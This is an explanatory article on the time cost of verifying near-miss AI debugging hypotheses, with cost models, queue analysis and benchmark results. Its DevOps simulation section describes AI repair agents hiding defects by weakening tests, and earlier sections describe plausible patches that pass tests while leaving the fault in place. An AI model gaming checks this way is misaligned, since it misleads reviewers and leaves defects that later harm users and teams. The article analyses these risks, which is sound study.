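# The cost of checking plausible but wrong AI debugging hypotheses

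## What a wrong debugging hypothesis is and what it takes to check one

Debugging means finding out why a program misbehaves and fixing it. Programmers have always done much of it by suspecting a cause, looking for evidence, and dropping the suspicion if the evidence contradicts it. AI tools built on large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text and code to generate more of it) can now suggest a cause in seconds. A developer pastes in an error message, or gives the tool access to the code and logs, and gets back a proposed cause, an explanation and often a code change. Tools can do some of the checking too, but someone still has to decide whether to believe the result, and that takes time whether the proposed cause is right or wrong.

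A debugging hypothesis is a testable statement of what causes a program's wrong behaviour. The reviewer is the person who must decide whether to accept the AI's output. This may be the developer who asked for it, a colleague, or the maintainer of a project to which a stranger submitted it.

### Failures, faults and fixes

The standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which a system stops delivering correct service, and it is what users notice. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the wrong internal state that leads to the failure. A fault can stay dormant until some input activates it.

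*Fixing the Defect*, a set of lecture slides by the software researcher Andreas Zeller, describes a chain from defect to failure. The programmer writes a defect, running the code turns it into a wrong value in memory, and the wrong value spreads until something visible breaks. A fix is a change meant to stop the failure, and it can cut this chain at any point, so it can remove the symptom and leave the defect in place. In one of Zeller's examples, a program computes the wrong balance for account 123, and somebody "fixes" it with a line that adds 45.67 whenever the account number is 123. Zeller calls this "ignorant surgery", though he accepts a workaround where nobody can safely change the faulty code, provided its author marks it as temporary. A set of instructions for coding agents in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) explicitly forbids the common forms of such fixes: catching an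 error and ignoring it, replacing a bad value with a default, and writing a special case for the one failing example.

The cause of a bug is mostly not a matter of opinion. Starr and Storey (2026), in *Theory of Troubleshooting*, cite an experiment by Böhme and colleagues in which twelve professional engineers diagnosed 27 real bugs and gave essentially the same explanation for each one.

### The steps of debugging

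The textbook way to debug is to reproduce the failure, form a hypothesis, test it, fix the fault and confirm that the fix worked. For forming and testing hypotheses, Zeller recommends in *Scientific Debugging* keeping a logbook that records, for each attempt, the hypothesis, its prediction, the experiment, the observation and the conclusion. A hypothesis counts as a diagnosis only when it explains what the programmer has already seen and predicts what they will see next.

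Li and Coblenz (2026), in *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, observed twelve experienced developers on 17 debugging tasks in their own code, for about eleven hours in total. On average, the developers spent 12% of their time reproducing the problem, 57% working out what was going on, 13% writing a fix and 18% validating it. In nine of the 17 tasks, they tried a fix and then had to go back to working out the cause. A correct AI hypothesis could save a lot of time by shortening the 57% spent working out what was going on.

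These developers voiced several vague suspicions at once, and none stated a formal hypothesis. One had four candidate causes for a form that would not fill itself in, but worked through the system from top to bottom before pursuing any of them, and found a fifth. Wrong guesses are normal without AI, too. Participants in *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* (2020) struggled to formulate correct hypotheses, and pointing them to suspicious places in the code did not significantly help. But developers can easily drop their own hunches because they know how little those hunches rested on, whereas an AI's hypothesis tends to come fully formed, with reasons to support it.

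### An invented example: the nightly import

Suppose a wholesaler loads its suppliers' files into a PostgreSQL database every night. The import program splits the files into batches. Each batch takes one of 20 database connections from a shared pool and returns it when it finishes. On some nights the import stops, and the log shows many batches that timed out after waiting 30 seconds for a free connection. A developer gives the log and the code to an AI tool. The tool responds that too many batches run at once and exhaust the pool, and that raising the limit from 20 to 50 will fix the problem.

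The connection pool really is exhausted, and the cause is a malformed record that appears in one supplier's file on some nights. The batch that handles this record opens a transaction (a group of changes that the database applies together or not at all) and updates the supplier's summary row, which locks that row against every other batch. The program then hits the malformed record and hangs with the transaction still open. Later batches from the same supplier need the same row, so they wait, each holding a connection. Once 19 are waiting, no connections are left, and unrelated batches begin to time out. Strictly, the fault to repair is the missing error handling that lets a bad record leave a lock behind.

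The mechanism is real. AWS's database documentation page *Lock:transactionid* describes idle open transactions that hold a row lock and block other sessions. In *How Blocking-Lock Brownouts Can Escalate from Row-Level to Complete System Outages*, Schneider (2026) deliberately produced something close to it by having one session hold a lock on one row. Throughput fell from about 700 transactions a second to almost nothing. In his worst configuration, the database could not clear abandoned connections, so they accumulated until they reached the server's limit of 95 and the server refused new ones.

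| Observation in the import example | If the pool is simply too small | If one bad record leaves a lock held |
|---|---|---|
| Batches time out waiting for a connection | Expected | Expected |
| All 20 connections are in use | Expected | Expected |
| Only some nights fail | Expected, if the load varies | Expected, if only some files contain the record |
| Big files fail more often | Expected | Expected, since more batches queue for the row |
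| What the 20 connections are doing | Running queries | 19 waiting on one idle session |
| Same file, record removed, pool still 20 | Fails again | Succeeds |

The developer already has the observations in the first four rows, and they fit both explanations. The last two rows are discriminating tests, meaning that their results differ depending on which hypothesis is true. The test in the fifth row takes seconds, because PostgreSQL's pg_blocking_pids() function lists the sessions blocking a given one. But somebody has to run it while the import is stuck, in the middle of a night when the record turns up. The test in the last row can wait until morning, but a developer is unlikely to think of removing that record without already suspecting it.

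Now suppose the developer just raises the limit to 50. Say three batches a minute queue up for the locked row, and the database cuts off any session that has sat idle in a transaction for ten minutes. At the worst moment 30 batches are waiting, and the hung one makes 31 connections. A pool of 20 runs dry in under seven minutes. A pool of 50 never does: after ten minutes the database kills the hung session, the queue drains, and the import finishes late but with no connection timeouts in the log. The developer closes the ticket. Some months later the supplier's catalogue has doubled, six batches a minute need the row, 60 pile up, and the failure is back. Meanwhile the batch with the bad record has not gone in on any of those nights. (Even without this arithmetic, a week of quiet nights would say little about a failure that happens only now and then.)

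In Schneider's tests, similarly, a configuration change stopped the connections from running out, but the work still stalled for as long as the lock lasted. Engineers at the database company PlanetScale describe a related MySQL incident in which transactions that needed the same rows had to take turns, and extra concurrency did not make the queue move any faster. Their remedy included a smaller pool.

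### Why a near miss is expensive

If the AI had attributed the timeouts to a printer driver, the developer would have rejected the idea on reading it. An absurd hypothesis contradicts something the reviewer already knows, so the reviewer can reject it without new evidence. The pool hypothesis contradicts nothing in view. It is a near miss, meaning a wrong hypothesis that fits most of the visible evidence, in this case because it names a real step in the causal chain, the one just after the cause. To check it, the reviewer has to make an observation that nobody has made yet.

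The most natural check also gives the wrong answer here. Programmers usually confirm a diagnosis by applying the fix and seeing whether the failure goes away. Zeller's slides treat that as proof after the fact that the defect was the cause, but attach the warning about ignorant surgery. The larger pool would pass this check. Researchers in automated repair call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, which is a weaker property than being correct. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, inspected 812 repairs by three language models and judged 72.7% of them defective, including some that passed every test. In 45.9% of the defective repairs, or about a third of the whole sample, the model had put the cause in the wrong place. They also warn about tests that the model writes itself. Such a test can contain the same mistake as the patch, so the patch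 passes even though the program doesn't do what it should.

The wording of a hypothesis doesn't help much in telling whether it is right or only nearly right. Diomidis Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that human errors come from many different slips, which a second person can often catch by thinking differently, whereas a language model produces probable-looking text, so even its faulty code looks right. Stated confidence is a poor guide too. In the tests reported in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), every model gave an answer more confidence when it was presented as the model's own than when a user supplied it, and the extra confidence did not track accuracy. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reviews earlier user studies, which found that explanations make people rely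 more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a model would answer follow-up questions. Reading the model's explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale and their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. None of this evidence comes from debugging, and a developer who can run the code is better placed to check an answer than someone who can only read it. Still, the evidence suggests that reading a hypothesis does little by itself to show whether it is right.

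Psychologists have named three errors a reviewer can make here. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation instead of seeking or weighing other evidence, as when the developer raises the pool limit without looking at what the connections are doing. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually after a run of successes. Anchoring is staying too close to the first explanation when judging later evidence, as when the developer sees a new timeout at 50 connections as a reason to try 80.

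### The parts of the checking cost

Checking a hypothesis properly can involve six pieces of work.

1. Reading the claim. For the import this is a minute or two.
2. Rebuilding context, that is, getting back into one's head how the relevant code works. One developer told Starr, Mann and Storey (2026), in *Theory of Developer Momentum*, of waiting 15 minutes for an AI agent and then having to find their bearings again. Another said that it depended on what the agent came back with: answering a question along the intended path was one thing, but if the agent had gone down a wrong path they first had to understand what had happened.
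3. Reproducing the fault. This may take seconds, or, with a failure that comes on some nights only, days.
4. Running a discriminating test. Thinking of one is often the longer part.
5. Undoing a failed fix, along with whatever people have since built on top of it.
6. Returning to one's own line of thought. Parnin and Rugaber (2009), in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed 10,000 recorded sessions of 85 programmers and found that coding started within a minute in only 10% of them. Those were ordinary returns to work, so the figure shows that picking up a thread is slow, but not how slow it is after a false lead.

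The first four can arise whether the hypothesis is right or wrong, but the last two arise only when it is wrong. Confirmation time and refutation time are therefore worth separating. Confirmation time is the time it takes to establish that a correct hypothesis is correct and use it to finish the job. Refutation time is the time it takes to establish that a wrong hypothesis is wrong, after which the job still has to be done. Whether asking the AI saves time on average depends on both times and on how often the AI is right.

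Checking a wrong hypothesis can also help a developer find the real cause. A developer who checks the pool hypothesis by looking at what the 20 connections are doing will see 19 of them waiting on one session, which refutes the hypothesis and reveals most of the real cause. A nearly correct hypothesis can lead a developer to the right part of the system, but it can also keep them looking there too long. Which happens probably depends on the test they choose.

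A reviewer can skip most of the list to save effort, but may then accept a wrong hypothesis or fix, which is called an escaped error. In the import example, the error causes trouble months later, and whoever is on duty that night has to deal with it.

### Who does the checking

The person who asks the AI chooses to spend the time, knows the problem, and can stop, but a colleague or maintainer is in a different position. If the developer sends the new pool limit to a colleague as a pull request (a proposed change to a code base, submitted for review before it is merged), the colleague sees a tidy explanation and a one-line change but was not there on the nights when the import failed. Rebuilding that context takes the colleague more work than it would have taken the developer. Spinellis points out that without AI, somebody who didn't understand unfamiliar code could not get far in changing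 it. An AI-generated change can pass the automatic tests without anyone understanding it, so the reviewer may be the first person who has to.

Some organisations deliberately send AI fixes to human reviewers. At Meta, an agent attempted repairs after test failures, and its patches went through static analysis, tests and an AI judge. Of the fixes generated during the three-month trial in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025), people reviewed 80% and engineers accepted 25.5% into the code base. So for every 100 fixes generated, people reviewed at least 54 that were not accepted. Engineers reject changes for many reasons besides a wrong diagnosis, and some told the researchers that even a fix they didn't use gave them a starting point.

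## A model of when checking costs more than doing the work

Asking an AI for a diagnosis can save or waste a developer's time. How often the AI has to be right to save time on average depends on a few durations that a team could measure. The formula below is this reference's own simple model, and the minutes in it are invented, though plausible for an ordinary bug.

### The break-even hit rate

Let T be the time a developer needs to diagnose the fault unaided, including the fix, and let a be the time to ask the AI and wait for an answer. The hit rate p is the probability that the answer is correct, c is the confirmation time and r is the refutation time. With the AI, the job takes on average

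a + pc + (1 − p)(r + T)

The developer always pays a. With probability p they pay c as well and are done. Otherwise they pay r and then do the whole job themselves. Asking saves time if this total is below T, which rearranges to

p > (a + r) / (T + r − c)

The right-hand side is the break-even hit rate. If the job takes 60 minutes unaided, asking the AI takes 3, confirming a correct hypothesis takes 10 and refuting a wrong one takes 25, that rate is 28/75, or about 37%.

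A correct hypothesis gets the job done in 13 minutes instead of 60, saving 47. A wrong one adds 28 minutes. The AI must therefore be right 28 times out of 75 (37%) to break even, the same threshold as before. If the wrong hypothesis is a near miss that takes 45 minutes to refute, it adds 48 minutes, slightly more than a correct one saves, and the threshold rises to 51%.

| Unaided time (asking 3 min, confirming 10) | Refuting takes 5 min | Refuting takes 25 min | Refuting takes 45 min |
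|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 32% | 62% | 74% |
| 60 minutes | 15% | 37% | 51% |
| 4 hours | 3% | 11% | 17% |

The left-hand column of percentages roughly matches the printer driver case, in which the developer can dismiss bad answers quickly and even a poor tool is worth using. If the developer can do the job unaided in the time it takes to ask and confirm (13 minutes here) or less, no hit rate is high enough to save time. The bottom row appears to strongly favor using AI on hard faults because it assumes that a four-hour fault is as quick to check as a one-hour fault, which is often untrue. If confirming and refuting also take four times as long, the threshold is 34%, close to that for a one-hour fault.

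T is the unaided search time on the faults that the AI gets right. When the AI is wrong, the developer does the full search either way, so the length of that search cancels out of the comparison. If the faults the AI gets right are mostly the easier ones and take 30 minutes, while the team's average is 60, the threshold is 62%, and a team that uses its average will be too optimistic.

The other is that r is an average over all the wrong answers the tool gives, so it can change when the tool does. Suppose a tool is right 40% of the time and its errors are mostly silly, taking 10 minutes each to refute. A job with its help takes 49 minutes on average. If a better tool is right 50% of the time, but its remaining errors are all near misses that take 45 minutes each to refute, the average rises to 60.5 minutes, slightly longer than working without AI. Tools won't necessarily improve in this way,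 but accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a tool saves time. The next section covers how often real tools are right.

### Wrong leads and escaped errors

The formula assumes that a refuted hypothesis leaves the developer where they started, and that the developer always refutes a wrong one in the end. Both assumptions can fail. In either case the fix is to add some extra minutes x to the cost of a miss:

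p > (a + r + x) / (T + r + x − c)

Suppose a wrong lead makes the later search 15 minutes longer because the developer keeps looking near the place the AI named. With r back at 25 minutes, the threshold rises from 37% to 48%. But x can also be negative, because the right check on a wrong hypothesis can reveal most of the real cause, as in the import example. If refuting the hypothesis shortens the later search by 15 minutes, the threshold drops to 22%. If it shortens the search by 28 minutes, a wrong hypothesis adds no time overall, so asking the AI can't lose time on average.

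Wrong hypotheses do more damage when the developer accepts them. Suppose the developer accepts 20% of wrong hypotheses after 45 minutes of checking, and each one leads to 300 minutes of later work instead of the 60-minute search. Each accepted error adds 240 minutes, so x is 20% of that, or 48 minutes. This raises the threshold to 67%, compared with 51% if the developer caught every near miss.

The 300 minutes are a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. Escapes are also the part of the calculation that a developer is least likely to notice, because at the time the developer seems to have closed the ticket successfully after 45 minutes of checking instead of the usual hour. A team that timed its jobs only until the ticket closed would count escaped errors as time saved.

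### When to stop asking

After a miss, the developer can ask the AI again. The time already spent is lost either way, so asking again is worthwhile only if the next try's hit rate is above the threshold. That rate will usually be lower than the first try's, because a miss is evidence that the AI may not be able to solve this fault.

Suppose the AI can solve 80% of faults of some kind, and each independent try at a solvable fault succeeds 60% of the time. Out of 100 faults, 80 are solvable, and the first try solves 48 of them. This 48% hit rate is well above the first threshold of 37.3%. Of the 52 faults left, 32 are solvable, and a second try solves 60% of those, or 19.2 on average. The second try's hit rate is therefore 36.9%, slightly below the threshold, so the developer should stop after one miss.

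A second try takes about 20 seconds longer, on average, than giving up on the AI. After two misses, the hit rate is 23%, and a third try takes about ten minutes longer than giving up. If wrong answers from this tool tend to take 45 minutes to refute, even the first try's 48% hit rate is below the 51% needed to break even.

The example assumes that the AI's tries are independent. Given the same log and the same code, a model may well produce variations on its first idea, and then the hit rate falls faster than in the example. If the developer adds new evidence, such as the fact that 19 connections are waiting on one idle session, the second try at the import problem probably has a better chance than the first. But by then the developer is also close to the answer, and a short remaining search raises the threshold. A reasonable rule might be to ask again only with new evidence. To learn whether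 people stop near the right point, we have to look at the experiments on debugging with AI, some of which involve repeated failed prompts.

### When the worker chooses how hard to check

The model so far assumes that the developer checks every answer and chooses only whether to ask the AI. In practice, people also choose how carefully to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models that choice for any worker with an AI tool.

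The worker chooses d, the probability of delegating the task to the AI, and s, the effort put into checking the AI's output. Both are between 0 and 1. A detection function φ(s) gives the probability that the worker notices an error if there is one. It is zero at zero effort and rises with effort, but each extra bit of effort adds less than the one before. One common form is φ(s) = 1 − e^(−αs), where α measures how good the worker is at spotting the AI's errors. A worker who notices an error redoes the task by hand.

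Using T for the cost of doing the task by hand, a for the cost of using the AI, p for its hit rate and V(s) for the cost of checking, the expected cost is

(1 − d)T + d(a + V(s) + (1 − p)φ(s)T)

The first term is the time it takes to do the work by hand. The second is the time it takes to delegate, which includes running the AI, checking its answer, and redoing the work whenever the AI is wrong and the worker notices. Checking takes V(s) whether the answer is right or wrong, so the model doesn't separate confirmation time from refutation time and can't represent how near misses differ from other wrong answers. If a check always takes v minutes and never misses an error, the break-even hit rate is (a + v)/T, the same as in the earlier formula when c and r are equal.

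Time isn't all the worker cares about here. They gain something if the task succeeds and lose something if it fails, and they may fail when working by hand too. If w is their own success rate, the task succeeds with probability

(1 − d)w + d(p + (1 − p)φ(s)w)

The worker chooses how much to delegate (d) and how much to check (s) to maximize the expected outcome minus the cost. For any fixed amount of checking, the payoff is linear in d, so the best choice is to delegate always or never. The three possible ways of working are therefore doing the task by hand, delegating and checking, and delegating without checking. A small change in the worker's skill or in the AI can turn the slope from negative to positive, and the worker then switches abruptly from never delegating to always delegating.

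The paper illustrates the jump with a numerical example. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer, who bears 30% of the worker's effort costs. If a worker who is poor at spotting AI errors delegates without checking, they save the effort of doing the task, but their chance of success falls by ten percentage points, which lowers their expected payoff by 1.4 units. They therefore do the task by hand if the effort is 1.3 units but delegate without checking if it is 1.5, so a 0.2-unit increase in effort lowers the success rate from 75% to 65%.

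In the second case, the worker gains 0.1 units and the employer has a net loss of 2.15. The employer loses 2.6 from the lower success rate and recovers 0.45 as its share of the saved effort. This happens because the worker has less at stake than the employer, not because anyone has misjudged the AI or given in to automation bias. Software teams often have the same split, since the developer who raises the pool limit gets to close the ticket while the company bears the second outage.

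Some improvements lower the success rate. If the worker facing 1.3 units of effort gets better at spotting AI errors, they eventually switch from working by hand to delegating with a moderate amount of checking. They then catch about 18% of the AI's errors and succeed 70% of the time, which is less often than when they did the work themselves. A better AI can have the same effect. If its success rate rises from 65% to 70%, unchecked delegation becomes worthwhile for anyone whose task takes more than 0.7 units of effort, down from 1.4. Someone who is poor at checking and whose task takes one unit of effort used to do it by hand and succeed 75% of the time. They now delegate it without checking and succeed 70% of the time.

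Huang and colleagues vary the model in about eight ways to see if the result survives. Adding a cost that grows with the amount of delegation makes the jump less sharp, so that some workers delegate part of the time, but the conflict with the employer remains. The conflict is worse when workers overestimate the AI, and milder when the employer can observe checking and pays for it. These results are all deduced from assumptions, and the paper doesn't test whether real workers switch as sharply as the modeled ones. A developer with a mix of bugs would presumably switch for some and not for others.

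### Whether a wrong answer spoils the second attempt

The model assumes that a worker who catches an error redoes the work as well as if the AI had never answered. This assumption seems likely to fail in debugging.

There are at least two reasons for doubt. The wrong answer may anchor the developer. The faults that the AI gets wrong are also probably harder than average, so the developer's usual success rate is too high for them even if the AI's answer has no influence. But a well-chosen check can make the redo easier. The paper partly accounts for this in one extension, where the redo takes only 80% of the original effort because the worker can reuse some of the AI's output. It has no extension in which the redo takes more effort or fails more often. With the 15-minute wrong lead above, the redo would take 125% of the original effort.

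Adding that to the illustration changes what the worker does. Suppose a worker's task takes 1.5 units of effort and they are a somewhat better checker (α = 0.2 on the paper's scale). In the original model they delegate, check lightly and catch about 11% of the AI's errors. Now suppose that after a wrong answer the redo takes 25% more effort and succeeds only 50% of the time. Catching an error is now less valuable, so the worker stops checking. If they don't realise that the wrong answer has affected them, they check as before and fail more often. The employer is worse off in both cases, so if wrong answers interfere with the redo, the original model understates the harm.

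The paper's one set of real data can't settle the matter. It comes from a study of chest X-rays, and Huang and colleagues use it to show how one would estimate the model's quantities, without claiming that it validates the model. They take one clinician and 38 cases, and count a case as correct only if the answer matches the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician got 17 cases right alone, the AI got 14, and the clinician with the AI got 15, in about two-thirds of the time. From this they infer that the clinician caught 9% of the AI's errors. But the inference relies on the assumption in question. The AI was wrong on 24 cases, and the clinician's help produced a net gain of one. The figures would look the same if the clinician had caught six of the 24 errors and then got only one of those six right. (A net difference of one case is also very little to estimate anything from.)

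Neither model allows for someone rejecting a correct answer. Huang and colleagues excluded the 4.9% of cases in the same data set in which the clinician seemed to do that. Developers can also reject correct hypotheses. If they wrongly reject one in ten and restart the search, the 37% threshold rises to 41%.

### Whether checking will get cheaper too

The thresholds above are for fixed costs, and AI is changing the costs. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI makes work cheaper to produce much faster than it makes it cheaper to verify. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) In their model, the cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge. Both of those are growing, so the cost falls quickly. The cost of verifying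 a task is

expert's wage × feedback latency / expert's experience

Feedback latency is the time it takes to find out whether a result is right. Their examples are milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Bugs span much of that range. A developer can test a diagnosis of a start-up crash at once, but testing a diagnosis of the import failure has to wait until the next bad record arrives or the supplier's catalogue has doubled.

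None of the three terms shrinks automatically as computers get faster, and Catalini and colleagues expect experience to shrink. People learn to check well by doing routine work, which AI is taking over. When experts correct an AI, their corrections also become training data, which lets AI take over more. They call the gap between what AI can affordably do and what people can affordably verify the measurability gap. They conclude that it is bound to widen unless somebody invests in verification. If the gap is wide, competition pushes firms to use unverified AI output.

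This paper is theoretical, and the widening follows from how it sets up the two costs. It doesn't measure how fast verification costs are changing in any occupation. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, similarly argues that producing a plausible scientific paper used to take enough work to filter out many bad ones, and that AI has weakened this filter without making review much easier. Ma also points out that every reader who wants to check a paper has to reconstruct reasoning the author never wrote down. Each colleague who reviews a code change has the same problem.

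The break-even formula supports part of this argument. If the AI answered instantly and for free, the threshold would fall only from 37% to 33%, but if refuting a wrong answer took half as long, it would fall to 25%. Producing hypotheses even faster would do little to help a developer who spends their time checking them.

But that also suggests the best reply, which is that AI can do much of the checking. Catalini and colleagues make much of this argument themselves. They set apart tasks with "easy verification", such as mathematical proofs and protein structures, where checking an answer is far easier than understanding how the AI reached it. They also show that in their model anything that shortens feedback, or lets an expert check more in an hour, lowers the cost of verification and narrows the gap. Debugging allows more of this than most work because one can run the program. An AI agent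 can write a test that reproduces the failure. If the import gets stuck at three in the morning, the agent can list the blocked sessions and save the result for the developer. If such help cut the refutation time for near misses from 45 minutes to 10, the break-even hit rate would fall from 51% to 22%.

They answer that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. As a made-up example, suppose the first model is right 48% of the time, and a second model screens its hypotheses, passing all the correct ones and rejecting 80% of the wrong ones. Then 82% of the hypotheses that reach the developer are correct. If the second model has similar blind spots and rejects only 30% of the wrong ones, that falls to 57%. The wrong hypotheses that get through are also likely to be near misses, and with near misses the developer needed 51% of hypotheses to be correct just to break even. So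 the screening still helps a little, but a developer who treated it as a thorough check would accept too many wrong hypotheses.

Shared blind spots are a serious problem when a checker only reads a hypothesis and gives an opinion. They matter less when the checker runs a test. For example, PostgreSQL lists the same blocked sessions no matter which model wrote the query. But a blind spot can still lead to a poor choice of test, since a model that has proposed a bigger connection pool may test the idea by making the pool bigger.

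On balance, the reply seems right for faults that a tool can reproduce on demand, where feedback takes seconds and a test that can tell hypotheses apart takes almost no effort to run. It seems much weaker for faults that depend on production load, rare data or the date. Ma raises a further difficulty for open-source maintainers. Even if the best models become reliable, people can keep submitting the output of worse ones, and maintainers have to check it.

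### Reviewers as a queue

The model so far counts only one person's time. When a colleague does the checking, other people's work has to wait until the checking is done, and this waiting time can grow much faster than the time spent checking.

The simplest model has one reviewer who takes changes in the order they arrive. Changes arrive at random, and the length of a review varies randomly around an average (technically, it follows an exponential distribution). Utilisation, written ρ, is the share of the reviewer's available time that reviews take up. The average wait before a review begins is

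ρ / (1 − ρ) review lengths

At 80% utilisation, a change waits four times the length of a review. If the number of changes rises by 10%, utilisation reaches 88% and the wait grows to 7.3 review lengths. For half-hour reviews, that is an increase from two hours to three hours and 40 minutes. At 95% utilisation, the wait would be nine and a half hours. With two reviewers sharing the queue, the wait is shorter but still nearly doubles, from 1.8 review lengths at 80% utilisation to 3.4 at 88%.

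If one change in ten turns out to rest on a wrong diagnosis and comes back later as a new version that needs another full review, that is enough to add that 10%. By the break-even formula, the developer who used the AI may have saved time on average, but the formula leaves out the time everyone else in the queue spent waiting, which nearly doubled.

*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) simulates a much more detailed version of such a queue. (DevOps is the practice of running software development and operations as one process.) Eight developers write changes, reviewers take them in order, automatic tests run, and scheduled releases carry the changes to users. One simulated team has two reviewers, weak tests and infrequent releases. The other has four reviewers and is better in every other respect. The simulation assumes that with AI a change takes 40% less time to write, is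 up to 50% larger, contains 35% more defects per line and takes 30% longer to review than a human change of the same size. It also assumes that reviewers are 20% less likely to spot each defect. Related studies inform some of these values, but nobody has measured any of them directly.

When AI writes three-quarters of the changes, the stronger team gets a change from first commit to release in 4.9 working hours, down from 5.6. The weaker team's time rises from 15.7 hours to 17.4, because larger changes and slower reviews add more time than faster writing saves. When AI writes all the changes, the weaker team's two reviewers have no spare time left, and the average wait for a review rises from 2.8 hours to 72, or nearly two working weeks. The 72-hour figure depends partly on when the simulation stops, because the average wait never settles when work arrives at least as fast as the reviewers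 can clear it.

This is the same steep curve as in the single-reviewer formula, but the simulation also shows that it depends on how many changes developers start. In the main runs, developers have an endless backlog and start a new change as soon as they finish one, so faster writing means more changes to review. Alenezi reran the simulation with developers starting changes at their old pace. The weaker team's lead time then fell by 2.5%, so the increase in the main runs had come from the extra volume. The quality problem was milder but remained. The share of releases that failed still rose by 26% in the weaker team and 41% in the stronger one, though the stronger team started from under 2%. So the argument about queues applies to teams that use AI to produce more changes, and much less to teams that use it to finish the same changes sooner.

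In the simulation, AI agents repair changes that fail the automatic tests. Alenezi assumes that 15% of the time an agent hides the defect instead of fixing it, for instance by weakening the test. In the stronger team, these agents unexpectedly raised the number of escaped defects per change from 0.026 to 0.036. Good tests catch many defects, which gives the agents many opportunities to hide one. The result depends heavily on the 15% assumption. In 600 runs with varied assumptions, agents always lowered the stronger team's failure rate when they hid fewer than 5% of defects, and almost never did when they hid 20% or more.

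In these queue models, reviewers give the last change in a long queue as much attention as the first, though real reviewers may not. In one of the variations by Huang and colleagues, workers have limited time, and some who would otherwise do a task by hand delegate it without checking because they lack time for anything else. An overloaded reviewer who responds in the same way keeps the queue short by approving changes they have barely read. Waiting times would then look healthy, but the errors that escaped review would appear later.

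## How often AI diagnoses are wrong on faults with known causes

Researchers usually measure how often an AI tool is right by breaking a working system on purpose, so that they know the cause, and asking the tool what went wrong. Most of these benchmarks use demonstration applications made of microservices, which are small programs that call one another over a network, running on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing such programs. A fault in one service often causes visible errors in another, so the tool has to trace the failure back to its cause. Most of the planted faults are problems such as a wrong port number or an overloaded machine, rather than mistakes in code.

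### Accuracy on planted faults

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest scores. The researchers gave six open models the alerts from 300 faults in two applications and asked for three ranked hypotheses, each with a location and a fault type. Variations in the set-up brought the total to 48,000 runs. On the smaller application, the best model (the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3) put the right location first in 36% of runs and the right fault type first in 42%, but got both right in only 31%. On the larger one, which had 15 fault types instead of 5, its best figures were 10%, 10% and 3.5%. The researchers chose models that a company could run on its own machines, so these results are a poor guide to how the best commercial models would perform.

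Newer models do much better. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 754 planted faults of 57 types in an online shop with 11 services (OnlineBoutique) and a ticket-booking system with 41 (TrainTicket). Every model worked from the same recorded state of each broken system and chose which logs, settings and code to look at. The average model named both the faulty component and the fault type in 59% of cases on OnlineBoutique and 49% on TrainTicket. GLM-5.1 scored highest on OnlineBoutique, with 78%, and GPT-5 scored highest on TrainTicket, with 68%. GLM-5.1 reached 86% on OnlineBoutique when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and was allowed more tool calls.

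*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 faults in live systems, adding harmless disturbances, such as a program that crashes and recovers, to distract them. A language model marked each diagnosis against nine yes-or-no questions about the fault's location, details and extent, and a diagnosis needed at least seven yeses to pass. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Kimi K2.5 gave passing diagnoses 38.1% to 72.6% of the time and repaired 40.4% to 78.5% of the systems. The agent with the highest repair rate must therefore have repaired at least about 6% of the systems without a passing diagnosis, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right.

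The highest accuracy comes from the most lenient scoring. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agent programs running Qwen3.5-Plus on 500 TrainTicket faults, and tested one of the nine again with Claude Sonnet 4.6. An answer counted as correct if it named the right service, even if it was wrong about the problem there. Accuracy ranged from 42.6% to 90.0%. For the program tested with both models, switching from Qwen to Sonnet raised accuracy from 79.2% to 90.0% and the price per fault from $0.21 to $4.64.

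Even Cloud-OpsBench, from November 2026, tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. The best models available now would probably score higher. However, Wang and colleagues gave each agent a list of possible components and fault types to choose from, which a developer with a real bug doesn't have.

### Right place, wrong cause

On OnlineBoutique, GPT-5 named the right component in 86% of cases but gave the full diagnosis in only 68%, so about 18 of every 32 wrong answers still named the right component. For GLM-5.1, the figure was 10 of every 22. Many of these answers are presumably near misses like the connection pool hypothesis.

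The gap between location accuracy and full accuracy is only a rough measure of near misses, because it includes some errors that would take a developer almost no time to correct. If an agent reports that a health check uses the wrong protocol when the mistake is in the port number, the developer will still look at the right few lines of a settings file. The gap also excludes near misses that name a different component. Many TrainTicket services depend on a shared database, and when it fails, errors appear in the logs of the services that use it. Some agents blamed one of those services, which is wrong but consistent with everything in that service's log. Qwen3.5-Plus found the right type of fault but the wrong component, or none, in about 15% of TrainTicket cases.

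### How wrong diagnoses arise

Lu and colleagues compared 154 failed runs with the evidence that a correct diagnosis would have needed, and sorted the failures into three families. Sometimes the agent never collected the decisive evidence, for example because it didn't compare the readings with those from before the incident. Sometimes it had the evidence and misread it, by taking a silent service for a healthy one or blaming whichever service produced the most errors. And sometimes it reasoned its way past the evidence. In about a third of the failed runs, the agent kept an early hypothesis although later results contradicted it. (One run can belong to several families.)

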